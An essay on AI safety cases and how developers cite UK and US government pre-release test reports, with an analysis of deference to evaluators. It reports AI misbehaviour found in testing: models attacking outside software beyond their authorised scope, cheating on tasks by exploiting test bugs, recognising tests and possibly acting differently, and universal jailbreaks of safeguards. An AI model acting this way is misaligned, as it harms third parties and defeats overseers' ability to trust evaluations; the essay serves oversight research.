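# Government test reports as evidence in AI safety cases

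## What is a safety case, and which governments test AI models?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft for decades. AI developers have adopted the idea since 2024, and some of their evidence comes from governments. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test leading models before release, and developers cite the results to explain why they think a model is safe to release. How much these results should reassure a reader depends first on what the developer is trying to show with them.

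### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives set out what has to be true for the system to count as safe enough. In the paper's illustration, the yearly chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths has to be below one in ten million. The arguments are a hierarchy of claims, which are statements that the argument and evidence are meant to support. The objectives are the claims at the top, and the claims below together imply them. The evidence supports the lowest claims and includes test results, expert studies and forecasts. The scope gives the conditions under which the argument holds, such as which safeguards are running and who can use the model.

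The system is assumed to be unsafe until the argument shows otherwise, so a developer that has only looked for problems and found none has not yet made a safety case.

Suppose a developer wants to release a model to anyone with an online account, and wants to claim that the model cannot give serious help with cyberattacks. A very small safety case might look like this:

- Claim: in this deployment, the model cannot give serious help with cyberattacks.
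  - Sub-claim 1: the model does not turn an unskilled person into a capable attacker. Evidence: a trial in which novices attempt hacking tasks, some with the model and some with only a search engine, and both groups do about equally well.
  - Sub-claim 2: the model cannot carry out an attack by itself. Evidence: the model, running as an agent with hacking tools, fails to get through a simulated company network.

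The argument is the reasoning that connects these lines. It has to show why the two sub-claims together support the claim above them, and why the evidence supports each sub-claim. This example has a gap because neither sub-claim rules out that a model might help a skilled attacker work much faster. The failure in the simulated network is also weak evidence unless the testers worked hard at elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. Buhl and colleagues say a main benefit of the method is that writing down the steps makes the weak ones easier to find.

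In November 2024, AISI published a template for arguments of this type, which it calls "inability" arguments. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that the template at one point puts evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting them. Without that argument, nobody has to explain why those particular tests are enough.

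Inability arguments have also become harder to make. In spring 2026, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete one of its multi-step attack simulations, the second model to do so. Sub-claim 2 would be very hard to defend for that model. Buhl and colleagues anticipated that once a system has dangerous abilities, the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards work, or that the system will not use those abilities to cause catastrophic harm. The useful evidence for safeguards is a record of skilled people trying to get past them.

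The scope can also include an expiry condition. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows a margin for a year of expected gains from better prompting and software tools, and for some further training. Once the model's gains exceed that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

### Where the method came from

The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the 1957 Windscale fire. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this as part of a shift from checking compliance with fixed rules to setting goals, which operators had to show they had met by whatever means suited the plant. Other British industries followed after disasters, including offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988 and the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham rail crash. Safety cases also spread to defence and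 aviation. The UK Ministry of Defence's standard, which writers on AI still quote, calls for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that the system is safe for its intended use and setting.

Safety cases are attractive for AI because any detailed rulebook would soon be out of date. In August 2024 AISI announced a research programme on safety cases and noted that two developers had already written them into their policies. Anthropic had included "affirmative cases" in a sketch of its rules for more capable models. Google DeepMind had listed a safety case "with red team validation", where a red team is a group that tries to break a system's defences.

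There is little evidence that safety cases improve safety. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that industries have mostly adopted them because they seem sensible. They also cite the danger, highlighted in the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan, that a safety case becomes a bureaucratic paper exercise. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the lack of data too, but say practitioners mostly consider the method effective.

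Feakins and colleagues raise an objection more specific to AI. A traditional safety case follows a system from design to retirement and relies heavily on engineers' early decisions. Feakins and colleagues think the AI version tends to begin when the model is finished and amounts to saying that the developer tested it and found nothing wrong. They contrast this with aviation, where the argument that an aircraft is safe rests on engineering choices throughout its development as well as on tests without a crash. Late testing still has some value, but the objection applies especially to government tests before release, which also come late and reveal little about how the developer built the model.

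### System cards and risk reports

The argument more often appears in a looser form, in system cards and risk reports. A developer publishes a system card with a model to describe the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. In a risk report, a developer states how much risk it thinks its models pose and why it considers that level acceptable.

Buhl and colleagues argue that a safety case has to explain why its information is enough, so a collection of relevant information or a checklist of good practice does not qualify. Even a long, careful system card can lack that explanation. For example, the developer might report the result of an outside cyber test in one chapter and conclude in another that the model is below its danger threshold, without saying how much the result contributed to that conclusion. A risk report comes closer because it ends in a conclusion about risk, but the developer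 may still leave sub-claims or scope unstated.

The threshold usually comes from the developer's safety framework, a company-wide policy on which abilities require which precautions. In a full safety case, the developer would also have to justify the threshold and explain why a model below it is safe enough to release as planned.

### The British and American evaluators

The British government set up AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and gave it its present name on 14 February 2025. AISI is a directorate inside a government department and has no regulatory powers. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that AISI relies on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee it access to new models before release. AISI had recently lost that access for 17 days. According to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach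 Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), the White House asked developers in September to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews.

By December 2025 AISI had evaluated more than 30 models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Its early tests covered misuse in cyberattacks and in chemistry and biology, the strength of safeguards, the ability of models to act autonomously, and effects on people such as manipulation. It has since done more work on how models behave when nobody has asked them to do harm. In September 2026, for instance, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services that they depend on.)

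CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in November 2023 and placed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, which Carvao (2025) read as a shift of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump switched the government's term for AI to "super intelligence". The switch extended even to official job titles, according to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). The center's agreements and published assessments up to the summer of 2026 carry the name CAISI.

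CAISI also works through voluntary agreements. It signed the first with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, and has since renegotiated them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 evaluations in total, including some of unreleased models. It also says that developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI says it focuses on "demonstrable risks", such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and it also examines foreign models for backdoors and other hidden behaviour. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). An order that President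 Trump gave in June 2026 led to a separate round of voluntary US tests of hacking ability, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026).

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries, including France and Japan, that have set up similar bodies. Some of these bodies compare methods with AISI through an international network, which met in Seoul in July 2026. The British and American institutes have also tested models jointly, starting with two in late 2024.

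### A test from access to report

A pre-deployment test is a test of a model before its developer releases it. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes how the institute runs one. The details have surely changed since then, but the description is still a useful guide to the testing that a line in a system card refers to. The model from the example above can illustrate the procedure, since its developer wants outside support for its cyber claim.

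AISI does much of its work before it receives the model. Its staff work out how an ability could lead to real harm and choose tasks that represent the steps toward that harm. They decide how to score the tasks and what to compare the scores with, usually the performance of people or of earlier models. They also draft the report, including the general form of its headline statements, and senior researchers and outside advisers review the plan. AISI likens this to preregistration, the scientific practice of fixing a method before collecting data. It plans ahead partly because an approaching release date leaves little time for quality checks.

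The developer then gives AISI access to the model. AISI asks for the version that the public will get and a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training to refuse harmful requests. It also wants to be able to switch safeguards off and to train the model further. In the example, this access matters because the testers would learn almost nothing about sub-claim 2 if the public version refused to attack the simulated network. AISI's staff also talk with the developer's own testers, who know the model best and can share their internal results.

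AISI tests models in tiers. Automated tests run first and take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If they show a worrying jump in ability, AISI spends another week or two on partly manual work, in which staff tailor prompts and tools to the model and invent new lines of attack. The most intensive tier can last several weeks and involves full teams of experts, sometimes with trials that measure how much the model helps human participants. AISI called this arrangement an ideal that it was still working towards, and said it did not yet know how reliably a reassuring result in a lighter tier predicts the result of a heavier one. This matters for the developer in the example because a model that looks weak in the automated tests may never reach the experts.

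Finally, AISI scores the results and reports them to the developer before release, so the developer can still strengthen a safeguard if the testers found a way around it. AISI has published some results itself, including those from its cyber tests of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

The developer now has a result it can cite under sub-claim 2, from a body that has no product to sell and, in some areas, has access to secret information about threats that no company has. But the test may have shown only that the model, with certain tools and after two weeks of effort, did not finish a particular simulated attack, while the sub-claim is that the model cannot carry out an attack by itself. AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for outside tests to certify a system as safe, so the developer has to argue the step from the result to the sub-claim itself. Readers of the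 system card, who may see only a few sentences about the test and cannot repeat it, have to decide how much to rely on them.

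## How do developers cite government test reports?

Some descriptions of government tests in system cards include scores and margins of error, while others include little more than the fact that a test took place.

### The joint reports of 2024

The first public reports were unusually detailed. In November 2024 the American and British institutes published a joint report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December they published another on OpenAI's o1. They tested both models on biology, hacking and software development, and also tested Claude's safeguards. They described their tasks and compared the scores with those of earlier models. The American institute found that o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model. It also reported getting past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases. Both institutes called their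 findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

When a developer cited one of these public reports, readers could look up how the testers had reached a score. OpenAI's recent system cards usually give readers only a short section written for the card instead.

### Outside tests in three OpenAI system cards

OpenAI published three major system cards in 2026: the *GPT-5.5 System Card* in April, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* in July and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* in September. They make a useful sample because each contains government results, some of them unwelcome to OpenAI, alongside results from private testers.

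OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two danger levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 High, and Astra became its first Critical model.

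The table lists the government tests in the three cards and, for comparison, two private tests by the research group METR and the security company Irregular. "Alignment" here means whether the model behaves as its developer and users intend, and "monitorability" means how easily an overseer can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. The last column shows whether OpenAI gave the result as a reason for the danger level it assigned the model or for releasing it.

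| Model | Tester | Subject | Figures or prose | Who wrote the text | Full report mentioned | Named as a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | CAISI | Biology | Prose only | OpenAI | No | No |
| GPT-5.5 | CAISI | Hacking | Prose only | OpenAI | No | No |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI | Hacking | Scores with margins of error | OpenAI | No | No |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI | Cyber safeguards | Prose, with the hours one attack took | Not stated | No | Indirectly |
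| GPT-5.6 | AISI | Hacking | Scores with margins of error | OpenAI | No | No |
| GPT-5.6 | AISI | Alignment | Rates of bad behaviour | Not stated | No | No |
| GPT-5.6 | AISI | Monitorability | Mostly prose | Not stated | No | No |
| GPT-5.6 | AISI | Cyber safeguards | Prose only | Not stated | No | Indirectly |
| GPT-5.6 | METR | Ability to do AI research | Prose only | OpenAI | Yes, with a link | No |
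| GPT-6 Astra | AISI | Alignment | Counts and rates | Not stated | No | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI | Monitorability | Scores | Not stated | No | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Irregular | Hacking | Scores | Not stated | No | Yes |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough. OpenAI says the committee relied on an internal version of the safeguards chapter for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The public version of that chapter includes AISI's findings, so the committee probably saw them, but outsiders can't tell how it assessed them.

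Authorship is often unclear too. OpenAI labels only the METR passage as its own summary and links to the original, so readers can compare the two. In other sections, OpenAI writes as "we" about its work with the tester, and I counted those sections as OpenAI's text.

In Astra's alignment section, the word "we" at one point seems to mean AISI, which suggests that AISI drafted at least part of it.

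Even exact figures can change between documents. In April, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. The figure in AISI's own publication was two of ten, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and OpenAI also used that figure in July. GPT-5.5's average score on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks was 66.7% in OpenAI's April card and 71.4% in AISI's publication. Both sources give GPT-5.4 a score of 52.4%, so they probably use the same measure. The change moved GPT-5.5 from second place to a lead over Anthropic's Mythos Preview, although the margin of error in the card was almost 16 points either way. In July, OpenAI reported a score of 85.0% for GPT-5.5 on AISI's expert-level tasks without explaining the difference.

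OpenAI gives three different AISI scores for GPT-5.5, with no test date or edition number to show which one a reader should quote. Each change in the score may have an innocent explanation, such as extra attempts, new tasks or a different way of counting successes.

### The CAISI paragraph on GPT-5.5, line by line

The card describes CAISI's cyber test of GPT-5.5 in five sentences. They are typical of a citation without scores, and each gives only some of the relevant information.

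1. OpenAI says that it worked with CAISI on testing before the launch, in cybersecurity and biology. This establishes that a test happened and who ran it. OpenAI does not give the dates, the length of the test or the number of people involved.

2. CAISI had access to "a representative launch checkpoint" and to a second checkpoint that refused fewer hacking requests. (A checkpoint is a saved state of a model at one point in its training.) "Representative" suggests that the first was close to the released model, but there is no identifier to show how close.

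3. GPT-5.5 did better than earlier GPT models on a set of capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles solved by breaking into a program to find a hidden piece of text, and on a test of finding software flaws. The reader learns the direction of the change but not its size. OpenAI names neither test and gives no number of tasks. It also compares GPT-5.5 only with its own models, so the sentence gives no idea of how GPT-5.5 stood against its competitors.

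4. Specialists who probed the model by hand saw "a marginal increase in capabilities" over GPT-5.3-Codex in finding flaws, exploiting them and choosing targets. This is the most informative sentence of the five. OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.3-Codex High, so a small gain over it would fit a High rating for GPT-5.5. OpenAI does not make that connection, though, and does not explain how large a gain would have stopped being marginal.

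5. The specialists used the launch version and switched to the less restricted one when they met a refusal. So refusals probably did not hold the result down much. OpenAI does not say how often the specialists had to switch.

The word "marginal" is hard to reconcile with other results in the same card. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 completed AISI's network simulation, which neither GPT-5.4 nor GPT-5.3-Codex had done. On Irregular's long attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 9% for GPT-5.4 to 26% for GPT-5.5. CAISI's specialists may have assessed different skills or had a higher standard for a real gain. Readers could tell which if they had CAISI's scores and task descriptions.

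The biology paragraph is similar. CAISI and other US government bodies tested whether the model could help expert biologists in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. They found no "broad increase" in such abilities over the helpful-only version of GPT-5. That wording does not rule out a narrow increase.

Both paragraphs compare GPT-5.5 with an earlier model and give no absolute level. Such a comparison can support a claim that the new model adds little danger if the developer has already shown that the old one is safe enough. The argument gets weaker each time the developer repeats it for a new model. If each of five models is slightly more capable than the one before, the fifth may be much more capable than the first, even if every report was accurate.

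### What the citations do in the argument

A developer can cite a test result as the main support for a claim, or as corroboration, meaning that the result could have contradicted the claim but did not. If a result does contradict the claim, the developer has to answer it. Some citations only record that testing took place.

#### Main support

OpenAI does not use a government result as its main support for a danger level in any of the three cards. It relied on its own tests against widely used, well-protected software to argue that GPT-5.5 was below Critical. In those tests, GPT-5.5 searched for flaws for several days and found some promising ones, but never built a complete working attack by itself. AISI's network simulation could not have settled the question, because it had no active defences and the Critical level concerns hardened targets.

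Irregular's tests of Astra had a larger role, as OpenAI listed them among the expert-led assessments when it explained the Critical rating. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, solved 34. Irregular's own report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives the same figures. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The stronger evidence for the rating came from inside OpenAI, where Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and built working attacks on both.

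#### Corroboration

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 contains a clear case of corroboration. Anthropic assessed the model itself and noted that METR's findings were consistent with its assessment. Anthropic's own work already gave the claim some support, and METR's findings made it a little more credible.

OpenAI has cited government results to corroborate unfavorable findings of its own. Its tests showed that Astra could do much more than earlier models without writing out its reasoning, which makes the model harder to monitor. OpenAI then cited AISI's measurement of the same ability. AISI estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra succeeds half the time on mathematics problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that the estimate might be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. It also said that it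 had not tested whether Astra evades monitors, so OpenAI could not fairly cite the result for a conclusion about monitorability as a whole.

METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks unusually often, for instance by exploiting bugs in the test environment, so it did not consider its main measurement reliable. OpenAI noted that METR's finding broadly matched its own experiments, in which it had seen more of certain kinds of misbehaviour than in GPT-5.5. METR still judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It based that judgement partly on other test results and on incident reports from OpenAI, so this conclusion was less independent than the finding about cheating.

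Sometimes the tester limits how far the developer can use a reassuring result. Apollo Research, a private group that tests models for deception, found little misbehaviour in Astra over three days of testing. But in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, and OpenAI included that conclusion in the card.

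#### Contrary evidence

AISI's safeguard tests have produced the most direct challenges to OpenAI's claims. For GPT-5.5, AISI needed six hours of expert work to build a universal jailbreak, a single attack method that defeats the safeguards across many forbidden requests. OpenAI changed the safeguards in response, but AISI could not verify the final version.

The disagreement is easier to see with GPT-5.6. OpenAI says it aims for safeguards that an attacker would need "considerable time and effort" to defeat. It used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and reduced the best one's success rate to zero. But AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing, often within hours, and some kept working throughout long tasks such as developing an attack that exploits a software flaw.

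OpenAI responds that it worked to reproduce and block the particular jailbreaks AISI reported, and that AISI had help a real attacker would lack, including the exact wording of the safety policies and live feedback from the filters. Both points are reasonable, but AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks, and blocking the known ones does not address those. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI argues more convincingly that severe harm takes a long chain of successful steps and that it can catch attackers at later ones, for example by reviewing and banning accounts. In a safety case, OpenAI would have to connect this argument to AISI's finding and show that the later barriers hold when the jailbreak works.

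OpenAI's section on red-teaming Astra's safeguards covers tests by four unnamed private organisations and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. The four private organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. The section includes no result from AISI, which had broken the safeguards of the previous two models.

The alignment chapter does cite AISI, for a result that is awkward for OpenAI. OpenAI says at the start of the card that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra showed unwanted behaviour, such as attacking outside software projects, in 60 of 499 samples. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did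 so in 2 of 500.

OpenAI's own test of a similar temptation had very different results. OpenAI planted a vulnerable server beside a hard hacking task and made the server off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into it in 59.6% of cases at the highest reasoning setting, and Astra never tried. The two tests differ in their details, so a model could behave well in one and badly in the other. But OpenAI's section on the AISI test reports only that Astra sometimes misbehaves, and leaves out AISI's comparison with earlier OpenAI models, in which Astra did worse. Readers of the section therefore don't learn that AISI's ranking of the models conflicts with OpenAI's.

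The section does include AISI's own doubts. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and if it attacks only targets it correctly believes are fake, the result is much weaker evidence about the real world. AISI was running further experiments on this when the card came out. OpenAI does not respond in that section. It says it was confident enough to release Astra, despite the fall in monitorability, because of the overall result of "our alignment evaluations".

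#### A record that testing took place

The US government's review of GPT-5.6 seems to have affected the release more than any other outside test discussed here, and it left the least information behind. In its June card for the limited preview, OpenAI said that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the wide release in July followed additional testing by CAISI, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions.

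The cybersecurity chapter of the full card, published that month, has sections on Irregular and AISI but none on CAISI. A reader who knows the news can infer that the government did not find enough to keep the model restricted. This is weak evidence about the model, because officials may also have weighed commercial or diplomatic considerations, and outsiders don't know what they tested. In a safety case, such a record could support a claim that the developer followed a procedure, but not a claim about what the model can do.

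### What safety frameworks promise

OpenAI applied its April 2025 framework to GPT-5.6. In the framework, it commits to having outside parties evaluate a model's dangerous abilities if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and if such testing is available and feasible. It makes a similar conditional commitment to have outside parties try to break its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group may also ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence. OpenAI can meet its commitments to outside testing using only private testers.

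In the same framework, OpenAI says it will publish the scope of its testing, its reasons for a release and any other decisive context, though it may summarise or redact this where necessary. This covers an outside result that decided whether to release a model, but OpenAI has much more freedom over a result that was only one consideration among many. Every government result in the three cards appears to have been of this second kind.

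In the 2025 versions of its policy, Anthropic promised to seek feedback from outside experts on its assessments and to notify the US government when a model needed more than the basic level of protection. Notifying a government is a much smaller commitment than letting it test the model, and smaller still than publishing the test results.

In its plans for models as capable as Astra, OpenAI said more broadly that it was committed to working "alongside governments, safety institutes, and civil society", and that it would recommend security controls to outside testers who run its riskier evaluations. It is hard to say what would break the first commitment. A promise to publish the tester's own summary, or to name the exact model tested, would be easier to check.

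## When is it reasonable to rely on an outside evaluator's word?

Suppose the developer from the earlier example sends its safety case to a regulator. The developer claims that the model cannot carry out a cyberattack by itself, and cites an AISI test in which the model failed to get through a simulated company network. The regulator did not see the test and can't repeat it. How much she should rely on it depends on what she wants from AISI.

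### Evidence, deference and delegation

She could treat the result as one piece of evidence that raises her confidence in the claim, alongside the developer's own tests and whatever else she knows. She could go further and defer to AISI. If it concluded that the model can't carry out such attacks, she would accept that conclusion in place of her own assessment. Or she could delegate, and let AISI decide whether the developer may release the model.

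A test can be useful evidence even if the tester is only fairly reliable. It makes sense for a regulator to defer to AISI only on questions that AISI can judge better. Delegating the release decision to AISI requires more justification, because that decision also depends on the model's benefits and on how much risk society should accept, and somebody has to answer for the outcome. Buhl and colleagues separate these roles: the developer writes the safety case, an independent party reviews it, and a board of directors or a regulator decides, though they allow that a regulator may sometimes both review and decide.

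Neither the British nor the American government has offered to decide whether a model is released. DSIT, the UK science ministry, ruled this out in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which set out the institute's role. In the US, President Trump's June 2026 order includes a clause against reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or clearance before release, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Officials can still have a large influence. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, which in practice is close to delegating the decision.

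In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) use "deference" differently, to mean reliance on AI advisers. They expect that AI systems may become too complex for people to assess, and that developers will then argue that a system is safe because a credible AI adviser says so. That argument needs evidence that the adviser is capable and honest. Relying on a human evaluator needs the same kind of evidence, but a regulator can question AISI's staff, check their past work and hold their institution to account.

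### The seven premises behind a citation

A developer that cites a government test in support of a claim relies on seven premises:

1. The evaluator tested this system.
2. The evaluator was competent.
3. The evaluator had enough access.
4. The evaluator was free to report what it found.
5. The system it tested is the one the developer released.
6. The developer relays the result faithfully.
7. The result supports the claim as strongly as the developer says.

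The best evidence that a test took place is a statement from the evaluator. Without one, readers may infer too much from a developer's past conduct. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). The earlier results could support a claim about the later model only with a further argument that the two models are similar in relevant ways.

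Readers can judge an evaluator's competence by its methods, its staff's qualifications and its checks on what a score means. For the 2024 report on o1, specialists from the American institute, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency read records of the model's attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were. Reading the records is important because a model can reach an answer by a shortcut, and its score then overstates its skill. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which an evaluator that looked only at scores would have missed.

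**Access.** The developer can list the versions it supplied, the safeguards it switched off, and the testers' time and computing budget. In their joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) said that they had tested the model for a limited time and spent far less than it would cost to pay a person to do the same tasks. They expected users to find techniques that the testers had missed. When testers have too little access, a model can fail a test but later succeed for someone with more time or money.

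Whether it is reasonable to rely on an evaluator's word depends partly on whether the evaluator is free to report what it finds. The evidence for this is its agreement with the developer, especially any right the developer has to edit or block publication. A restriction is hard to spot from published reports alone, because readers may take silence for good news. The British institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology and did not publish the findings. It may have had good security reasons, but a reader can't tell whether the findings were reassuring. The early American agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for any public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

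An identifier for the tested version and a list of later changes would help show that the tested model matches the released one. In the o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that the version they tested lacked some of the safeguards planned for release and had trouble using software tools. The missing safeguards could make the tested model look more dangerous than the released one, and the trouble with tools could make it look less capable. The institutes made no claims about other versions, so anyone who applies their scores to the released o1 has to justify doing so.

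Readers can check a developer's summary of an evaluation if it comes with a link to the evaluator's full text or the evaluator's written approval. A developer can fail to relay findings faithfully without writing anything false. For example, OpenAI's section on AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra left out the unfavourable comparison with earlier models. OpenAI's o1 system card mentioned the government tests and openly said that it did not include them, which left readers with nothing to use.

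The developer needs to show how the test result supports the safety claim, usually by explaining how the harm would come about. A common mistake is to claim more than the test supports. AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area is weak evidence of how much the model would help in another.

If each of the seven premises had a 95% chance of holding, independently of the others, all seven would hold only about 70% of the time. For a 90% chance that all seven hold, each would need about 98.5%. These figures are only a rough guide, because real premises are not independent and some can hold partly. If a premise fails, the claim may still be true, but it loses some or all of the support the developer was counting on, and the developer has to find support elsewhere.

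### How to write the premises into a safety case

A sentence such as "AISI tested our model and it could not complete the attack" asks the reader to accept all seven premises at once. The developer could instead write each premise as a separate claim, specific enough to be wrong. Safety engineers use the word "defeater" for a fact that would undermine a step in an argument, and a good claim makes it obvious what its defeaters would be. For the imaginary test of the simulated network, the entries might look like this:

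| Premise | Claim in the safety case | A defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | AISI tested this model from 2 to 13 March. | AISI tested only the previous model. |
| Competence | Skilled people can complete the simulation, and AISI checked the records for technical faults. | A fault in the simulation stopped every attempt at the same point. |
| Access | AISI had a version that does not refuse, and made ten attempts at $500 each. | The model finishes the attack with a budget of $5,000. |
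| Freedom to report | AISI may publish any result without our consent, except details useful to attackers. | The agreement gives the developer a veto. |
| Sameness | We released the checkpoint AISI tested, and have since added only an output filter. | The developer trained the model further in April. |
| Faithful relay | AISI approved this summary, and we link to its report. | AISI's report contains a partial success that the summary omits. |
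| Bearing | The model cannot break into an undefended small-company network by itself at this budget. | The model succeeds on a similar network with different software. |

The claim in the last row is much narrower than the developer's original claim, so the developer has to either provide other evidence for the other kinds of attack or narrow its claim.

This format also makes it easier for the regulator to divide her work. She can settle the dates with one message to AISI and give the budget question to a technical adviser. If the agreement with AISI is confidential, the developer can note that too, and she can decide whether to ask for it.

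### Should the evaluator's judgement replace the reader's own?

Suppose the regulator has checked the premises and found them sound, but has also read some of the records and thinks the model came closer to success than AISI concluded. Philosophers disagree about what she should do with her own opinion.

One answer comes from Joseph Raz's theory of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), which mainly concerns authority over action, such as a government's. Raz argued that an authority is legitimate for a person if she would better act on the reasons that apply to her by following its directives than by relying on her own judgement. The directive then replaces some of her reasons rather than adding to them, which Raz called pre-emption. Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). On this view, if the regulator has good grounds to think that she is more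 likely to reach the truth by believing AISI than by working the matter out herself, AISI's conclusion should replace her own reasons about the model's hacking ability.

Deferring to AISI is attractive when it is right more often than the regulator. Suppose AISI is right in 90% of cases and the regulator in 70%, and that their errors are unrelated. If she overrules AISI whenever they disagree, she will be right 70% of the time, and AISI's work will not have helped her. If she always follows AISI, she will be right 90% of the time.

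Jennifer Lackey has argued against pre-emption on the grounds that if an expert's word replaces a person's own reasons, that person has no way to notice when the expert says something outrageous. Lackey thinks we should treat experts as advisers and weigh their testimony with the rest of the evidence. Suppose AISI reported that a model could not write working malware, but the regulator had a police file on criminals who had used the model to write some. On Lackey's view, the regulator should plainly use the file. A defender of pre-emption could reply that the file shows that AISI is not an authority on this question. But the regulator would have to take the file seriously to find that out, and pre-emption seems to require her to set it aside.

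The same figures also support weighing AISI's conclusion against the regulator's own judgement instead of simply adopting it. Both will be right in 63% of cases and both wrong in 3%, so when they agree, they are right about 95% of the time. They will disagree in the other 34%, and AISI will still be right in 27 of those 34, or about 79%. If the regulator needs 90% confidence before she accepts a claim, she should accept it when she and AISI both support it, and ask for more evidence when only AISI does. If she always adopted AISI's conclusion, she would treat it as 90% reliable and accept the claim in both situations.

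For a safety case, then, weighing seems better than deferring when the regulator has some competence of her own. If her opinion is no better than a coin toss, weighing it gives the same result as deferring to AISI, which is right 90% of the time whether she agrees or not. She also can't weigh AISI's reasons when they rest on secret information about threats that she isn't allowed to see, so she has to defer on that part or disregard it.

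A layperson may face two experts who contradict each other. AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, while OpenAI maintained that AISI had help that real attackers would lack. Alvin Goldman's "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to choose between experts: the arguments they give, whether other experts agree with them, other people's assessments of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

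The regulator could use all of these. She may not understand the jailbreaks, but she can see whether each side answers the other's points. For example, OpenAI did not address AISI's expectation that further testing would find similar attacks. She can ask other testers, though their agreement counts for less if they share the same blind spots. She can also check who has credentials in security research and take into account that OpenAI sells the model.

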